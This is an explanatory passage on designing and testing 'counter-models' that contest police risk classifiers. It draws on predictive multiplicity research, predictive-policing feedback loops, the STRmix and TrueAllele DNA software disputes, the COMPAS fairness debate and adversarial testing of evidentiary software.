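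Police records will still supply many of the inputs, since the counter-model has to score the same cases as the police classifier. A useful experiment is to train two versions of the counter-model, one with the number of past stops and arrests and one without. If a person's score falls sharply without those inputs, it depended mainly on police contact, as Robert McDaniel's score may have.

### What the counter-model should optimise

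An objective function is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, and a person has to choose it. *Demystifying AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses the example of a computer searching for the typical length of a probation sentence. The computer arrives at the mean if it minimises the squared distances between its answer and the actual sentences, and at the median if it minimises the absolute distances. For sentences of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 64 months, the mean is 20 and the median is 10, and the data do not determine which of these is "typical".

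Accuracy is a common objective, but it works badly for rare events. If 200 people in 10,000 will be involved in a shooting, a model that flags nobody is 98% accurate. RisCanvi has a milder version of this problem. Among people released in 2019, 71.5% of its predictions were correct, but it missed 84.3% of those who reoffended. A counter-model with a similar miss rate would contradict most correct flags along with the false ones.

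A builder who wants fewer false flags can choose the dissent threshold u by weighing the harm from each kind of error. Let F be the harm of visiting someone who would never have been involved in a shooting, and M the harm of failing to visit someone who would. If c(x), the counter-model's score, is a reliable probability, a visit is worthwhile when c(x) × M is greater than (1 − c(x)) × F. This is the same as requiring c(x) to exceed F / (F + M), so the builder can set u to that fraction. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless visit, u is 0.1. The calculation assumes that a visit prevents the shooting. If visits seldom do, missing one does less harm and the threshold should rise.

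The counter-model could also predict a different outcome from the police classifier. Chicago's score combined the risk of shooting someone with the risk of being shot. A counter-model that predicted only the risk of being shot might show that a person's high score mostly reflected danger to them, which is a reason to offer protection and not surveillance. Like Elkin-Koren's public system for online content, this model would add a concern that the decision system leaves out. A difference between the two models' predictions would not be evidence that the police classifier had failed at its own task.

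Builders can also impose conditions on the model. Singh and Castillo required that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. Then, among models that performed within 1% of the best one, they looked for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. On the 2019 releases, the largest gap between any two groups fell to 5%, with little loss of performance.

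### Near-equal models that disagree

Singh and Castillo could run that search because many models made about equally good predictions. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) introduced the term predictive multiplicity for cases where such models give conflicting predictions for the same individuals, and devised two ways to measure it. They start with the most accurate model of a given type, h₀, whose error rate is R(h₀). Its competitors are all models of that type with an error rate of at most R(h₀) + ε, where ε is a small tolerance such as one percentage point.

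Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction depends on the choice of model, meaning that at least one competitor would change it. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the operator replaced h₀ with a single competitor.

Marx and colleagues illustrate ambiguity and discrepancy with 100 data points, which could stand for four groups of 25 people who differ in two yes-or-no features. People with exactly one feature are true cases and the rest are not. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can classify any three of these groups correctly but never all four. Four different classifiers are therefore 75% accurate, each failing on a different group. Replacing one with another changes the predictions for the two groups on which they fail, or 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Everyone gets a wrong prediction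 from one classifier and a correct one from the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

When two models disagree about a yes-or-no prediction, one of them is wrong. So if the baseline model h₀ has an error rate of R(h₀), and the competing model's error rate is at most ε higher, their discrepancy (the share of cases on which they disagree) can't exceed 2R(h₀) + ε. A less accurate baseline model allows more disagreement.

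Marx and colleagues then measured multiplicity in eight American datasets, most of them about rearrest. For each person, they found the most accurate linear classifier that reversed h₀'s prediction and checked whether its error stayed within the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data, the best linear model misclassified 32.7% of the 5,380 people, ambiguity was 44%, and discrepancy was 17%. Because the team had balanced each dataset so that half the examples were positive, these percentages don't apply directly to a police list on which true cases are rare.

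The same team tried a method that needs less computation, training 1,100 logistic regression models with different settings. For the COMPAS data, this found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A builder who trains a few alternative models and finds little conflict may therefore be missing more.

Conflicts can affect some groups more than others. In predictions of violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. For rearrest in general, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reported 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. Its results also changed with the performance measure used to define "near-equal". Because the size of the problem and the group most exposed to it both vary, a builder has to measure them on local data.

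Recent results vary just as much. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that random elements of training, such as the order in which a model receives its examples, produced ambiguity of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy. Singh and Castillo found less conflict in Catalonia. Their 78 near-equal models gave identical predictions for nearly 70% of people, and two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time. By their formula, that rate could have been as low as 55% for 78 models that were each wrong about a third of the people.

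The models in Catalonia agreed even though they gave quite different weights to the same features. Singh and Castillo suggest that their fairness and rehabilitation requirements may have narrowed the choice of models. They also searched for models under a time limit, so nearly equal models outside their pool could produce more conflicts.

### Why disagreement does not show an error

If two equally accurate models disagree about whether to flag someone, the person's treatment depends on which one the police bought. The decision is arbitrary because accuracy is no reason to prefer either model. But one of them must be right, and it may be the one that flagged the person.

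When two models make the same number of mistakes on a test set, each is right in exactly half of the cases on which they disagree. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so their remaining mistakes must split evenly. This holds only when disagreements in both directions are counted. Among only the classifier's flags that the counter-model disputes, an equally accurate counter-model may be right much more than half the time, because most flags on a rare event are false.

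Arbitrariness can still justify a review. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should be able to contest them and have a say in choosing the model. They suggest that an authority might give such people the favourable prediction, or not use the model.

Singh and Castillo tested a favourable rule, which gives each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. A person then counts as a likely reoffender only if every model classifies them as one. On the 2019 releases, their original model wrongly labelled 43.0% of the people who did not reoffend and missed 17.0% of those who did. The lowest-risk rule wrongly labelled 27.8% and missed 31.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%.

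They defend this trade-off on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and acknowledge the harm to public safety. The same rule would suit a list that leads to surveillance or searches, but not gunshot alerts, because someone may need help.

A builder can also report how divided the models are over one person. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose the conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority. If 20 of 50 near-equal models would flag someone and 30 would not, the ratio is 0.4, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the models split evenly. They also define δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen value δ. They argue that such figures could help companies meet the EU AI Act's requirement for information about accuracy for specific persons.

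The conflict ratio could mislead an adjudicator who doesn't know which way most of the models voted. If the police classifier flags someone and 48 of 50 alternative models would not, the ratio is only 0.04, although almost every alternative contradicts the flag. A dissent should therefore report the number of models on each side.

A flag can be wrong even when all the models agree on it. Singh and Castillo found that models disagreed mostly about people near the decision threshold, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar result. A counter-model that resembles the police classifier will mostly contest borderline flags and miss the classifier's confident mistakes.

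### Training a model that makes different mistakes

A counter-model helps only where it is right and the classifier is wrong. Two systems' errors are correlated when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 490 of 9,800 uninvolved people (5%), and a counter-model used alone would also wrongly flag 5% of them. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 25 false flags. If they share 147, their errors are strongly correlated, and the counter-model will confirm 147 of the classifier's mistakes.

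In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) state the limit in general terms. The share of cases on which two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, and it reaches that sum only when the models never make the same mistake. The researchers trained two models to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. One was 87% accurate and the other, a neural network, 79%, so they could have disagreed on up to 34% of reviews. They disagreed on 10%, which means many of their mistakes coincided. The models were of different types but had learned from the same reviews, processed in the same way. Language models share mistakes too, which complicates the choice of a critic.

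Frohnapfel and colleagues tested the effect of shared data. They generated artificial cases, half of which had labels as random as a coin toss, so they knew in advance how much conflict there should be. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed sample, the trees made similar predictions even on the coin-toss cases. Just 200 trees, each trained on a different random selection from that sample, came much closer to the correct amount of conflict. On real survey data about employment, 253 trees that shared one training sample again produced the fewest conflicts.

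A builder can easily retrain the model on different random selections of police records to measure how much a prediction depends on which cases happened to be in the sample. This method can't reveal offences that nobody recorded, because every selection comes from the same records. To account for those offences, the counter-model needs different sources or a different target.

A builder wants the counter-model to disagree with the classifier's mistakes, and only a test on known outcomes can show whether it does. Disagreement alone is a poor goal for training, because a builder could increase it by adding noise to the inputs until the counter-model disagreed at random. Frohnapfel and colleagues kept only models whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's. Even with this limit, which is much looser than Marx's one point, they had to keep the noise small.

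### Setting the threshold and testing the dissents

The builder needs separate sets of cases for training the model, choosing the threshold, and testing. Splitting them by date is best, because a deployed model learns from past cases and predicts future ones. Singh and Castillo trained on people released before 2019 and tested on the 1,881 released that year.

Splitting the data by date still leaves recent outcomes incomplete. In 2019 nobody could yet know whether a person released in 2017 would stay out of prison for five years, although some had already returned. The training data for 2015 to 2018 therefore contained only people who reoffended. Singh and Castillo got better accuracy by including those years than by leaving them out, but they also give the missing non-reoffenders as one reason why choosing the lowest score worked so well. A police counter-model with an eighteen-month target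 would have the same gap over a shorter period.

Once the model is trained, the builder tries different values of u on the middle set of cases. Raising u makes the counter-model contest more false flags, but also more correct ones. After choosing a value, the builder uses the final test to measure how often the counter-model contests each kind of flag.

In another invented example, 200 of 10,000 people are true cases. The classifier flags 120 of them and wrongly flags 490 other people, so 19.7% of its 610 flags are correct. The counter-model dissents from 70% of the false flags, or 343, and from 20% of the correct ones, or 24. If the adjudicator accepts every dissent, 147 false flags and 96 correct ones remain, so 39.5% of the remaining 243 flags are correct.

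Suppose the two systems shared training data and the counter-model contests only 30% of the false flags. It removes 147 false flags and the same 24 true ones. Of the 439 flags left, 21.9% are correct, barely better than with no counter-model.

| | Separate data | Shared data | Random dissent from 20% of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags contested | 343 of 490 | 147 of 490 | 98 of 490 |
| True flags contested | 24 of 120 | 24 of 120 | 24 of 120 |
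| Dissents that are correct | 93.5% | 86.0% | 80.3% |
| Flags left | 243 | 439 | 488 |
| Remaining flags that are right | 39.5% | 21.9% | 19.7% |
| False flags removed per true case lost | 14.3 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

The share of correct dissents is the least informative figure in the table, although it is the one a vendor would most like to advertise. Since 490 of the 610 flags are false, a program that dissented at random would be correct 80.3% of the time. The shared-data counter-model is correct 86.0% of the time, only 5.7 percentage points more.

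A more useful measure is the number of false flags removed for each true case lost. With separate data, the counter-model spares about 14 people a needless visit for each true case it loses. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the costs F and M. The counter-model loses 24 true cases whether or not the systems share data, so comparing only the losses would show no difference between the two versions. Neither version contests the classifier's decisions on the 80 true cases it missed.

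Random dissent is easy to beat, so the builder should also compare the counter-model with the simplest alternative, raising the police classifier's own threshold t until it too leaves 243 flags. If at least 96 of those are right, the counter-model has added nothing. The builder should make the same comparison within each district and racial group, because a counter-model that does well on average can still rarely contest one group's false flags.

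The test included only 120 true flags, so a measured loss of 20% is compatible with a real rate from about 13% to 27%. A force that flags a few dozen people a year would need several years of outcomes to estimate how many true cases its counter-model discards.

### When a "true case" is a recorded arrest

The figures in the table mean little if the 200 true cases are just the people whom the police arrested. Suppose the 10,000 people are split equally between a northern and a southern district, and 200 people in each commit the offence. The police patrol the north heavily and arrest 160 offenders there, but they seldom patrol the south and arrest only 40. The records then show 200 "true cases", and people in the north appear four times as likely to offend as people in the south, although the actual rates are the same.

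This is label bias, and it affects both the counter-model's training and its test. A counter-model trained on arrests will give higher scores in the north, as the police classifier does, and it will do better on the test as a result, because the test also uses arrests as labels. The test will count a dissent as correct when the classifier flags a southern offender whom the police never caught, and as an error when it flags a northerner whom they arrested by mistake. The 39.5% would then be the share of remaining flags that were followed by an arrest. Officers may also watch flagged people more closely, which makes an arrest more likely and the flag look more accurate.

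Kristian Lum and William Isaac used drug crime in Oakland, California, to demonstrate the problem in a 2016 study. Lum summarises it in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*. They combined a health survey with census data and estimated that drug users lived throughout the city. Recorded drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of neighbourhoods as elsewhere, according to an American Mathematical Society column on the study. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with many minority residents, where the police had already made most of the arrests.

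Researchers simulated what would happen if officers found additional crime wherever a predictive policing program sent them. The new crime records made the program recommend the same places more strongly, creating a feedback loop in which patrols led to more patrols.

Lum discusses some of the study's limits in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The health survey placed drug users at their homes, though people also use drugs elsewhere. Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, not dealing. She adds that the feedback loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

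The study was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) notes, did not use predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol said it didn't forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol thereby conceded the point about labels, and a sensible rule for a counter-model would be to avoid targets that depend heavily on police discretion. PredPol's founders later reported that in Los Angeles the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This could mean that the software added no bias, but analysts who relied on the same records could have been biased in the same way.

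*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop mathematically, using an urn with one ball for every recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each morning someone draws a ball to decide where the only officer will go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Each visit to B is slightly more likely to add a ball, and the extra balls lead to more visits, which add more balls. In the long run the officer is sent only to B, even though the two areas are almost the same. If the rates are exactly equal, the final split depends on the starting balls and early luck, so it may be uneven even though the areas are alike.

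Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. The area with more incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols, based on estimated rates of drug use. When the urn model used only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all patrols to that area.

### What independent data can and cannot repair

The loop affects crimes that residents report less, because a resident can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. In Ensign and colleagues' model, adding such reports reduces the distortion but does not remove it. In the example above, area A has 47.6% of the crime, and their formula gives it 46.4% of patrols when reports and officers' discoveries are weighted equally. That error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. Lum points out that reporting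 also varies between neighbourhoods, so residents' reports can be biased too.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no access to the program's code. A filter discards some of the discovered incidents before the program learns from them, removing a larger share where officers go more often. If police make 90 visits to one area and 10 to another, and find crime on a tenth of visits to each, they record nine incidents in the first area and one in the second. If the filter keeps a tenth of the records from the first area and nine-tenths from the second, each contributes 0.9 incidents on average, which matches their equal crime rates. In year-long simulations of PredPol, forecasts with the filter fluctuated around the correct rates, while unfiltered forecasts did not settle around them.

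The builder of a counter-model for place forecasts could train it on filtered records and compare it with the police program. Where the two disagreed, the police forecast might reflect past patrols more than crime. To filter the records, the builder would need to know where officers had patrolled and which incidents they had discovered themselves. The filter also assumes that officers notice crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they overlook drug use on a campus but search for it on a street corner, the remaining records will still be biased, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might then fail.

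Data about individuals need a different correction. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped people in the street and searched some of them. Black people were searched far more often than others, but among those searched they had the lowest rate of recorded crime. A standard remedy is to weight each record by the inverse of the person's chance of being searched. If the police search one in ten people of a certain kind, each search result counts ten times.

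Nobody knows those chances exactly, because they depend on the weather, sudden events and other things that the forms don't record. Ren and colleagues therefore learned the weights by training two parts of a program against each other. One part was trained to tell searched people from unsearched ones, and the other to set weights that made this impossible. Their method performed better than the alternatives they tried on the New York data. But no weighting can recover information about a kind of person whom the police never search, because there are no records to weight.

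Independent records also have gaps. Hospital records can confirm that someone was shot but rarely who fired, and the Oakland survey showed that drug arrests misrepresented drug use but did not identify individual users. The builder can still test the same dissents against several outcomes, such as arrests, convictions and hospital admissions. If the counter-model does better than random dissent only when arrests count as the true cases, it has probably learned to predict what the police will do.

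## Rival software in criminal cases

Lawyers, journalists and researchers have run criminal evidence through a second program, or checked the predictions of criminal justice software against what later happened. These exercises are the closest precedents for a counter-model, though nobody designed them as one. The best-documented cases involve mixtures of DNA from more than one person.

### A murder case with two DNA programs

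A likelihood ratio is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio of 1,000 counts against the suspect as strongly as 1/1,000 counts in the suspect's favour. Neither figure is the probability of guilt. Most laboratories calculate the ratio with the programs STRmix or TrueAllele, according to *When algorithms testify* (2026).

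In October 2011 someone strangled Garrett Phillips, a twelve-year-old boy, at his home in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with the family. They collected dozens of DNA samples from the flat, the body and the boy's clothes. The state police laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample that allowed a comparison, except a mixture from the fingernails of the boy's left hand, which contained too little information for the laboratory to include or exclude him.

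In 2013 the laboratory turned to Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele, but the result was inconclusive. Prosecutors still obtained an indictment in 2014. They later had the laboratory's data sent to the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, where John Buckleton, one of the program's developers, analysed it. According to *Ruling*, the STRmix developers' account of the case, he reported a likelihood ratio of 526,000 against Hillary, with a cautious lower bound of 335,000.

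The boy had contributed about 100 times as much DNA to the mixture as the other person. Instruments show DNA fragments as peaks on a chart, and a very small peak may be a trace of a person's DNA or only noise. Laboratories therefore ignore peaks below a set height, called the analytical threshold. In the STRmix analysis at the state laboratory's threshold of 50 units, eleven genetic variants in the sample corresponded to Hillary's and none remained unexplained. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, argues in *When choosing DNA data changes the answer* (2024) that a threshold of 30 would have kept more data, and that the STRmix analysis excluded him when it included those data. Cybergenetics and the makers of STRmix both have a commercial interest in their own version.

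The judge, Felix Catena, excluded the STRmix result without deciding between them. His *Decision & Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (2016) accepted that scientists generally regard STRmix as reliable, as New York requires of a scientific method. But the state police laboratory had never validated STRmix on its own samples. The program needs six settings that vary between laboratories, and Buckleton had taken some of them from other sources. He had also set the rate of stray DNA fragments in a sample to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Buckleton acknowledged that this was only "next best practice".

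Catena also excluded a simpler match statistic of 39 million, because it couldn't account for Hillary's variants that were missing from the sample. Buckleton himself had testified that the statistic was unfair to the defendant. Prosecutors complained that they had had no chance to present evidence about validation, but Catena rejected the complaint in *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA* (2016). He acquitted Hillary on 28 September, as reported in Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016).

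An adjudicator might likewise accept a police counter-model in general but reject its output because nobody had tested it on that force's cameras or records. Trying several programs also raises the risk of a false match. In Potsdam, prosecutors sought the STRmix result after TrueAllele had given them nothing they could use. If four programs each had a 5% chance of wrongly implicating someone, and their errors were unrelated, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 19%. Whoever runs a second program should therefore record every program tried on the case, including those with inconclusive results.

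### One sample, two very different numbers

In a federal drug case in California, results from STRmix and TrueAllele both favoured the defendant, but their strength differed enormously. At the defendant's request, a laboratory tested two drug packages for DNA. The criminologist William Thompson (2023) studied the results for one of them in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not having contributed to the mixture. TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population was used to represent a random person.

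The size of the ratio matters once a judge or jury combines it with other evidence. Suppose the other evidence put the odds at 100 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was on the package. Dividing by 24 lowers those odds to about 4 to 1, while dividing by 1.2 million turns them into odds of about 12,000 to 1 against.

Thompson compared the two calculations at each DNA location the laboratory had tested. He traced the gap to differences in modelling, thresholds, and estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed. He also criticised TrueAllele's procedure for assigning ratios at some locations as ad hoc. He argues that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions", so developers should validate their programs on samples of known origin that closely resemble the evidence.

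In a commentary on Thompson's study, TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, and his co-authors Butt and Wilson (2023) attributed the gap to the amount of data each program had received. They reported that TrueAllele used 210 peaks from 21 locations, while STRmix used only 24 peaks from 14. They then reran STRmix at thresholds from 0 to 90 units. The table gives their reported results as ratios in favour of the defendant not having contributed.

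| Threshold | Peaks that STRmix used | Ratio in the defendant's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (used in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

At a threshold of 10, STRmix's ratio came close to TrueAllele's lower figure, which supports Perlin and colleagues' explanation but doesn't refute Thompson, who had listed thresholds among the contestable assumptions. More data didn't always give a stronger result, since the ratio fell when the number of peaks rose from 38 to 54. Changing one setting moved STRmix's ratio by a factor of about nine million, far more than the original gap between the two programs.

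This doesn't mean an analyst should try several thresholds in each case and choose a ratio, because the ratio can't show which threshold is right. The right threshold depends on how small a peak the laboratory can reliably distinguish from noise, which most laboratories decide before they see a case. Buckleton co-wrote another reply, *Commentary On* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2024), which raised five points about Thompson's study.

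The case never went to trial. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence, and the court accepted a plea agreement in March 2023. The defendant benefited because the programs agreed on the direction of the evidence, even though they disagreed about its strength. Operators of a police counter-model should fix its settings before anyone sees the case, then report how much its output changes when those settings change. The adjudicator should know if a small change in one setting would remove the counter-model's dissent.

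### How often DNA programs disagree

Laboratories can compare programs on mixtures prepared from known people, where the correct answers are known. Cheng (2021) compared STRmix with EuroForMix, an open-source program, on 129 mixtures. For known contributors without rare variants, 84% of the two programs' likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other, and the other 16% differed by more. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, describes the two programs as being in close agreement, with ratios that typically differ by less than a factor of ten for mixtures and match to four significant figures for samples from one person.

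Such tests have not settled how reliable the software is on hard samples. In a draft review of DNA mixture methods, the American standards agency NIST (2021) found too little public data for outsiders to assess them, HSToday reported. NIST issued the final version in December 2024.

The Potsdam ruling didn't keep STRmix out of other courts. It rested on one laboratory's missing validation, so it gave other judges little reason to reject the program itself. In New Jersey, lawyers for Paul Caneiro argued that nobody had shown the software to be reliable by the standards of software engineering. After a hearing, Judge Marc Lemieux refused in March 2025 to exclude evidence from two versions of it (*Order*, 2025).

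### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

In the dispute over COMPAS, the American risk score, both sides examined the same predictions and largely agreed on the figures, but disagreed about which ones showed whether the score was fair.

Julia Angwin and three colleagues at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published *Machine Bias* in May 2016. They obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. It had rated 28.0% of the black defendants who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 47.7% of the white defendants who did.

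Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that July. It argued that a given score meant about the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had reoffended, a share known as the score's predictive value. Northpointe said the gap in false positive rates arose because the groups had different base rates. In the Broward data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended overall.

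An example with two groups of 200 people shows why a tool that satisfies Northpointe's measure can fail ProPublica's. The tool finds 60% of the reoffenders in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 60 | 24 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 20 | 8 |
| Predictive value | 60 of 80, or 75% | 24 of 32, or 75% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 100, or 20% | 8 of 160, or 5% |

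The false positive rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Raising group B's rate to 20% would mean flagging 32 people by mistake. Keeping the predictive value at 75% would then require 96 correct flags, but only 40 people in group B reoffend. Lowering group A's rate to 5% instead would mean five mistaken flags. At a predictive value of 75%, the tool could then make only 15 correct flags, so it would miss 85% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of group B's.

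Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the predictive value, and r the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false positive rate is then

r × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v.

If two groups have the same r and v but different p, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone by mistake (v = 1). The groups' false positive rates and predictive values can both be equal if r differs, but then the tool misses a larger share of one group's reoffenders.

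ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been rated as risky by COMPAS, while Northpointe counted how many of the people rated as risky went on to reoffend. More data could not show which comparison matters more, because that depends on whose treatment one wants to equalise. There was still a factual question about how well new charges measure reoffending, since they can reflect where police look as well as what people do.

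The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in July 2016 that judges could keep considering COMPAS scores at sentencing. It required the reports given to judges to warn, among other things, that studies had questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The court did not choose between the two measures and left that dispute to sentencing judges.

Two years later, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the Broward data to build something closer to a counter-model. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), they report that a model using only a person's age and number of previous convictions was about 67% accurate, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. Their model gave defendants a reason to ask what the commercial product added, but it didn't show which individual scores were wrong, because models of similar accuracy can disagree about the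 same people.

The builder of a police counter-model has to choose between the same two measures of fairness. If the builder tunes it to equalise false positive rates, it will contest more flags in group A, even though flags in both groups are equally likely to be correct. An adjudicator who doesn't know about that choice could mistake the extra contested flags for evidence that the police classifier is less accurate for group A.

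### Testing forecasts of place

In October 2023, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, tested forecasts from Geolitica, formerly called PredPol. Each forecast gave a type of crime and its likely place and time. The reporters compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018 with the crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the right type. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

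More than 99% of the forecasts that the reporters tested were wrong. The forecasts were for places that officers had not patrolled, so Geolitica couldn't explain the low success rate by saying that patrols had prevented the crimes. Unreported crimes could explain some of the misses, but probably few of those for robbery and burglary.

The software may have done better than guessing despite its low success rate, because even in a bad neighbourhood most blocks have no burglary on a given shift. If one block in 2,000 had a burglary per shift, forecasts that came true 0.4% of the time would be eight times better than random choices. Officers following them would still go to 250 places for each burglary. To judge the software's value, the police would need to compare it with a simple alternative, such as returning to the blocks with the most burglaries last month.

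Plainfield's police had already stopped using the software when the test results came out, and a captain told The Markup that officers had rarely used it. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, took over parts of its business. The test still gave other police forces a figure to ask vendors about.

Victor Rotaru and colleagues reported a success rate of about 90% for the University of Chicago model described earlier. This figure is roughly the chance that the model ranks a place and week with a crime above one without. A model can do well on that measure even if nearly all its forecasts are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 combinations of block and shift have a burglary, and that a model places 40 of those 50 among its 5,000 highest scores. It ranks the combinations well, but 99.2% of those 5,000 forecasts are wrong.

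Rotaru's team also used the model to examine the police. The model divides the city into areas about 1,000 feet across and learns how crimes in one area tend to precede crimes in others. The researchers modelled arrests too, so they could simulate how arrests in richer and poorer areas would respond to a rise in crime. In every year they studied, simulated arrests rose only in the wealthier areas. Ziosi and Pruss report that the researchers attributed this to police having limited resources and tending to prioritise wealthier neighbourhoods. They proposed allocating patrols by need.

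This evidence concerns how the police treat whole districts, so it could support a dissent from a patrol plan but not from a flag on a particular person. Rotaru's team also warned that crime logs contain reporting and surveillance biases that statistical corrections can't reliably remove. For instance, if residents of poorer areas report a smaller share of crimes, the model will underestimate how much crime there gets no police response.

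### Letting the defence choose the test

A defendant may not need a rival program to challenge the one that police used. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) propose that the defence should test the original program under the conditions of the case, to find out whether a program that works well on average also works on evidence like the defendant's. They call this robust adversarial testing.

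They argue that existing checks don't answer that question. Reading a program's code can reveal programming mistakes, but not how often the program gives wrong answers. Validation studies measure errors, but on samples that may differ from the evidence, and people with a stake in the product often run them. Perlin co-authored seven of the eight TrueAllele validation studies that NIST's draft review listed. Even a study without such conflicts could find a low overall error rate for a program that is right about 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong about the other 1%, which might include the defendant's sample.

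Abebe and colleagues define the test mathematically. Let A be the program and Q a distribution of inputs, such as DNA mixtures from two people. A function, check(A, Q), returns "pass" if the program performs acceptably on Q and "fail" if it does not. The defence selects a family of relevant distributions, F, and the program passes only if check(A, Q) returns "pass" for every Q in F. The outcome therefore depends on the distribution in F on which the program performs worst.

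The defence carries out the test in three steps.

1. It assembles the data universe, a collection of inputs with known answers. In practice this means pooling data from existing validation studies, such as a public database with several hundred DNA mixtures.
2. It selects the features of the case that might affect the program and finds test inputs that share them. If the sample contained 100 picograms of DNA, one distribution might consist of mixtures with 95 to 105 picograms. Others might match the number of contributors, the laboratory equipment, or several features together.
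3. It chooses a performance measure and a passing score. For DNA software, the measure might be how often the program wrongly links someone to a sample. Published research would guide the choice of score, and the standard would rise as better methods appeared.

Abebe and colleagues say the method could also apply to face matching. Suppose police identified someone from a photograph taken at night. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 searches, the software makes 48 false matches, an error rate of 0.48%. The 1,000 searches that used night-time photographs produced 30 of those errors, a rate of 3%, while the 9,000 that used daytime photographs produced 18. If the highest acceptable error rate were 1%, the software would pass on the full set but fail on night-time photographs.

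That failure would support the objection that the software's general error rate doesn't justify relying on this match. It wouldn't prove the match wrong, because 97% of the night-time searches produced no false match. A second face program could return another candidate, or none. The defence could use both methods, but the test needs only permission to run the police software and suitable photographs of people whose identities are known.

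Finding enough suitable cases becomes harder as the defence matches more features. NIST's draft lists more than 20 factors that influence DNA software. Just 20 factors would give 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three. Many of these combinations will have few test samples or none. Under the proposal, the program fails if a group is too small to measure the program's performance with confidence, on the grounds that its makers haven't shown it works for that group.

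Running many tests also produces some failures by chance. If each of 190 checks had a 5% chance of failing a program that met the standard, the program would fail about nine or ten of them on average. The defence would need stricter statistical limits for each check, or a short list of features chosen before it saw the results. Otherwise almost any program would fail, and judges would learn little from the failure.

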